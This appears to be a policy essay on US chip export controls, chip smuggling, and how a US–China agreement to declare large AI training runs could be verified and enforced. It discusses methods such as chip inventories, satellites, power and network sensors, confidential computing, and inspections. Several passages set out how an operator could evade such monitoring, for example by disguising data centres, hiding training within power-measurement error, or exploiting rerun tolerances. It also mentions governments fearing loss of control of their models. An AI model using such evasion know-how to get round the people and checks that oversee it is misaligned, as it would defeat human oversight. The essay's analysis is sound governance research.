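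Huang argues that the export controls give a large market to Chinese competitors. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling this "a disservice to our country". Beijing's restrictions on imports of the H20 and H200 support his view that China is trying to replace American chips. But China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, so it might have favoured Huawei without them. Huawei's output is still small, which suggests that the controls have so far deprived China of more compute than they have encouraged it to produce. That could change by the 2030s, and better algorithms already let developers do more with each chip.

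### Why so many chips got through

The smuggling of 2024 and 2025 was mainly a failure of verification, because officials did not routinely know where chips were after the first sale. Evidence of a shortfall at Megaspeed came from Nvidia's count of the company's servers, years after the imports began. Weak capacity made this worse, since the bureau had too few officers abroad to visit many data centres. Even with more officers, it would have needed a way to choose which data centres to visit, and location checks could have provided one.

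Most of that smuggling happened before President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, so a change in the policy's aim cannot explain it, though it does explain much of what followed. If most of the 879,000 chips the bureau then approved were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, the licences covered more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled up to that point. Better verification would not have stopped those exports, because they were legal. China's own import restrictions seem to have held back deliveries more than American rules did.

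The government's priorities may also have affected enforcement. Megaspeed was the first company it had added to the Entity List since October 2025. A staff shortage could slow such decisions but would hardly stop them for a year. The rule on rented chips came in the same month as Megaspeed's listing, and the bureau said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. This is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and it may mean the push for stricter controls came from elsewhere in the government.

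If every chip exported since 2023 had supported location checks, large smuggling operations would probably have been discovered sooner, and some buyers would have given up. Many others would have rented chips in Malaysia or Singapore instead, which they could do legally until November 2026. Better verification would therefore have reduced smuggling by much more than it reduced Chinese developers' access to compute.

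## A verifiable US–China agreement on frontier AI

The United States can restrict chip exports without China's consent, but it cannot see what Chinese developers do with the chips they already have. An agreement could let each government see how the other country's developers use their chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes one in enough detail to examine. Each country would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of compute. Developers would be forbidden to carry out such a run unless they declared it and let monitors follow it.

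National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large data centres to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical body run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access when the two did not match. The agreement would not limit what anyone could build. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but thinks it plausible if both governments would give up the option of surprising each other to avoid being surprised.

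### Checking the declarations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the developer train the declared model as it claims? Does the model meet the agreed rules? Do the declared runs account for everything the known data centres did? Are there any hidden data centres? An agreement that only required declarations would need little testing of models, but monitors would still have to answer the other three questions.

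| Method | What it can detect | What it shows the rival | Whether it works today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Chips missing from declared data centres | How much compute a country has and who owns it | Partly, since researchers can trace most chips to an owner |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Satellites show what they would see anyway, but electricity records show more | Mostly, above about 10,000 H100s |
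| Sensors on networks and power supplies | Work that the operator did not declare | When a data centre is busy, and with what kind of work | Only in research |
| Checks inside secured hardware | Whether a run followed the rules | Ideally only a yes or no | Not reliably enough for a treaty |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips that someone adds, removes or alters | The site's layout and equipment | Yes, at gates and fences |
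| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Whatever the source knows | Yes, but unpredictably |

*Chip inventories* already cover most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips belong to companies it can name. They think further research could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. If those were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, they could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

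New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Monitors would also need access to the factories in China that supply Huawei. Export controls give owners of smuggled chips good reason not to declare them, so an agreement might have to promise that a declaration would not lead to prosecution.

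Satellite images reveal data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Those owners were not trying to hide. If a government disguised a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

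How much this matters depends on the threshold. At 40% of top speed, 10,000 H100s need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 need almost eight years. If the threshold is 10²⁶, satellites can find most of the single sites that could break the rule quickly, unless someone disguises them. If it is 10²⁵, a site with 1,000 chips, which would look like a supermarket in satellite images, could break the rule in about nine and a half months.

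Some proposals would set the limit much lower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI until developers can make them safely. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, the number that fills two servers. Satellites could not find groups that small, so the agreement would depend on inventories and informants. Even a high threshold would have to come down as better algorithms achieved more with less compute.

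Sensors can record what a known data centre is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that intercepts every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device stores a *hash* of the traffic, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data, while the operator keeps the data itself. If monitors later ask about a particular day, the operator has to give a separate secure computer data that match the hash. That computer checks the data without showing them to the monitors. The device would not stop secret work inside the building, but the operator would struggle to get the results out unrecorded.

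Power use offers another check, because the declared work should explain the electricity consumed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200. Related recordings include training hidden within work declared as ordinary service to users. Measuring precisely enough is difficult in a large data centre. One with 200,000 H100s performs about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If sensors can estimate that total only to within 10%, the operator could hide about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time and 10²⁶ in less than five months.

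*Secured hardware* could reveal less than either kind of sensor. Some AI chips, including the H100, already offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data secret even from the owner of the machine and can certify what software is running. Monitors could then rerun small parts of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. If a fraction *f* of the parts is false and monitors rerun *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false part is

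1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the parts are false and monitors rerun 300 of them, the chance of catching at least one false part is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Reruns do not always match exactly, so monitors have to accept small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Reruns also show only that the declared run was genuine, so monitors need other evidence that nothing else was running.

The hardware is a weak point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this use of secured chips as still needing research, and notes that attackers repeatedly broke into SGX, an earlier secure area on Intel's processors. China would also have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States chips designed by Huawei, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

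*Inspections* need the least new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's fences and gates as highly feasible within two years. The START nuclear treaty provides a precedent, and data centres already have fences and cameras. Monitors at the gate could count chips going in and out but would not learn what they compute.

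*Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies* could expose a project that every other method missed. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as nearly ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work. If 100 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But a government can lower that chance by choosing loyal people and watching them. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years, and a secret AI project could employ far fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace.

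Baker and colleagues recommend combining several methods so that one can catch what another misses. Three independent checks, each with a 50% chance of catching a violation, would together catch it 88% of the time. Sensors, secured chips and gate monitors are not fully independent, though, because all of them would miss a data centre that nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as the threshold falls.

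### What could be verified now

The broadest study of these questions is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Harack, Trager and colleagues sort possible agreements into five categories and judge how well states could verify each one, both in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | In 2025 | After five years' work |
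|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share what is known about AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources | Work together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to an emergency in computer systems | No | Maybe |
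| Regulate | Set rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Politically, a state must be willing to risk the other side misusing what it receives. Agreements to pool resources avoid most of this problem because the partners can see what happens to their contributions. Weapons are the hardest case because they move around and armed forces will not let a rival examine them closely.

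Daley's proposal falls under rules for data centres, so Harack and colleagues would say that states could not have verified it in 2025 but could within a few years. Under their approach, the two countries would build a neutral data centre that both had inspected and neither controlled. Developers would send it hashes of their work as they went along and the encrypted data later. The centre would check the data against the rules and report only the result.

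Harack and colleagues prefer starting with the confidential computing features that chips already have and developing monitoring devices outside the chip, because new features inside the chip would take years to design and spread. A separate device can be simple enough for older factories to make and for both sides to inspect, and might take only several months of focused work to develop. They admit that nobody knows how hard or expensive it would be to install such devices everywhere.

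Their "yes" for data centres is encouraging because they assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and developers who can train one model across many small sites. But if developers can do that, it becomes more important to find small data centres, and satellites are bad at finding them. The neutral centre can check the work that developers submit, but neither government could be sure that the other side had submitted everything.

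Chinese and Western researchers have since written about the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, draws lessons from past cooperation. It starts with a practical point: before any device can help, governments have to turn their goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "develop AI responsibly" could become "no training run above 10²⁶ operations began without notice."

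The Safe AI Forum paper groups the ways of checking these claims into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats them as complementary. It also considers how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. Such research seems the most useful first step, since neither government is likely to put the other's device in its data centres without having helped to design or test it. The paper says that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

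### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests could look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so each side would sometimes need to send inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

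Daley tells this story because neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching the right place, and seven a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no one could calculate whether the result was good enough, because that depended on how much harm one secret test would do and how much risk each government would accept.

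Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that judging verification "adequate" is always partly political, and that opponents of a deal can exploit this. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but it was uncertain how well this would work or whether the digging would expose it. Opponents of a test ban stressed that the method might succeed, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable hidden data centre as proof that the agreement was unverifiable.

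More monitoring may not settle the argument, because inspections that reassure one side can reveal the other's secrets. Daley takes this point from Coe and Vaynman and adds that AI makes the problem worse. Even a list of when a laboratory's chips were busy, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, could show how often the laboratory starts new experiments and when its next model is due. The rival can also keep the list and analyse it years later with better AI. A government that fears this will restrict the data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

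Daley's remedy is *filterability*, which means that the monitoring system should separate the one fact the agreement needs from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they should not have seen is not enough. A power meter read every second gives a rival more than 31 million readings a year, compared with 52 answers from a device that answers one yes-or-no question a week. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

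The cycle Daley describes is plausible but not inevitable, because better monitoring has sometimes made agreement easier. Spy satellites made SALT I possible, and the factory-gate scanner helped make the INF Treaty acceptable. The scanner succeeded because it measured one thing and both sides knew what it was. Improvements of that kind should help with AI too, whereas a system that collects everything, with a promise of careful analysis, would probably have the effect Daley fears. Some exposure is also unavoidable, because the purpose of the agreement is to give warning of large runs, and a laboratory that declares one in advance reveals part of its schedule to its rival.

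### Responding before the model is copied

Discovering a forbidden training run is useful only if somebody can respond in time. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 500,000 take about six. If the finished model's weights fill two terabytes, they can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes, and closing the original data centre after that would achieve very little.

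Diplomacy is slow by comparison. If monitors needed ten days to notice a suspicious run and another ten to arrange a visit, the run on 100,000 chips would be two-thirds complete when they arrived, and the one on 500,000 would have finished two weeks before. Daley therefore wants monitoring during runs and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious ones. Daley also wants the two countries to agree on penalties in advance, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to the other's market, which could deter a breach but not undo it.

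An agreement can save time by making it a breach to refuse to cooperate with inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors do not always need to prove the underlying violation, since they can presume one when a party won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Requiring advance notice also saves time. If the rules require 60 days' notice of large training runs, monitors need only show that a run is large and undeclared, without working out what the model is for.

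Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from a single point. This should work when a company breaks the rules and its government wants to stop it, but it will not work if the government ordered the run. Their study deals with technical feasibility and does not cover who would respond to a violation or how.

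Chips that stop working unless their digital licence is renewed regularly, perhaps every week, could allow a faster response. If either country could refuse a renewal, it could switch off the other's data centres, including those used by banks and hospitals. If both had to agree, a cheating government would veto the shutdown of its own chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve such actions, which guards against abuse but slows the response.

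The remaining deterrent is the threat to end the agreement and race ahead, which works as long as the rival can catch up with the cheater. If a few weeks' lead produced a lasting advantage, retaliation would come too late, and neither better sensors nor larger fines would fully solve the problem. The agreement's enforceability therefore depends heavily on how decisive governments believe a lead in AI would be.

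### Where the official talks stand

The two governments are discussing much more modest measures. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of that summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

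The first session of the US–China dialogue on AI took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carries the Chinese announcement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. None of these steps commits either country to slow AI development or admit monitors.

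The incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other and the attack looked like a deliberate military operation. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Either government could also stay silent about an embarrassing incident, much as a company can under a law that lets it decide whether its own incident must be reported.

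In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this meant that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Of the examples in the Oxford Martin report, rules for weapons were the hardest to verify after five years' work. The two leaders could still agree on such a rule because both probably want their own commanders in charge anyway. They planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

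### Is verification or shared interest the main obstacle?

Harack and colleagues argue that verification can turn a deadlock into a workable compromise, because a state that cannot check whether its rival is complying may reject a deal it would otherwise want. Baker and colleagues think this mistrust already affects domestic policy, and write that lawmakers in both countries have backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country. On this view, better verification would reveal an interest the two countries share but cannot see because of mistrust.

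Companies have made a similar case. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo argues that such tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. It has a commercial interest in this argument because it supplies equipment for verification research, including the H200 and sensors used for the power measurements described above.

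Daley holds that verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists. He points out that a country that is behind may welcome advance warning of its rival's training runs, while the leader gives up part of its advantage. Recent diplomacy fits this. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)), saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. But Xi's support for safeguards in general is weak evidence that he would let American monitors into Chinese data centres.

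The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that methods for controlling AI are falling behind the technology and that the talks could buy time for them to catch up. It sees this as a shared interest that both governments may be underrating. If both leaders came to believe that they might lose control of their own models, a lead over the other would matter less to them. A serious incident could persuade them of this, though it could also convince one side that it needed to win the race quickly.

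If verification were the main obstacle, the two governments would probably agree on a limit and then argue over inspections, as the superpowers did in 1963. The announcements from Washington and Shenzhen don't mention any limit on training. A lack of shared interest therefore looks like the larger obstacle for now. This evidence is not conclusive, because officials may avoid proposing limits they think nobody could check.

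Better verification tools would not have produced a training agreement in Shenzhen, but they could matter a great deal if interests change after a crisis. If rules for data centres need several years of preparation, governments that wait for the crisis will have only whistleblowers, spies and satellites. Research on these tools also costs little compared with the data centres they would monitor, so it is worth doing even if an agreement is unlikely.

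### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Daley finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful for method but unreliable for strategy. Negotiators face many of the same questions, such as what they can see from outside, what an inspector would learn by accident, and how much doubt they can accept. Like a nuclear programme, a large training run also needs specialised equipment from a few suppliers and a building that satellites can usually find.

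Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and an extra hundred warheads did little to change that. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point beyond which a lead stops mattering. If a small lead could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have much less reason to accept restraint.

Frontier AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that a model can be copied in 27 minutes. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. A large data centre is harder to inspect than an enrichment plant without exposing unrelated secrets, because it may serve a search engine, a bank and an intelligence agency at the same time.

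The nuclear example is perhaps most misleading about how long scientists will have. A group of scientific experts from many countries spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and many of these methods later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley takes this as good evidence that scientists can build a shared technical basis before governments agree on a treaty, but he says they will not have twenty years for AI. He suggests short rounds of joint testing that could begin unofficially.

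The 1963 negotiations also offer a more hopeful precedent. The superpowers could not agree on underground nuclear tests, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect largely by itself. They set up a hotline the same year. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and could next agree to declare only the very largest training runs, which need data centres that satellites can usually see. Such an agreement would miss a great deal, and more each year as algorithms improved. But it would need few inspectors at first, and would let both governments practise checking each other's declarations before they had to rely on them.
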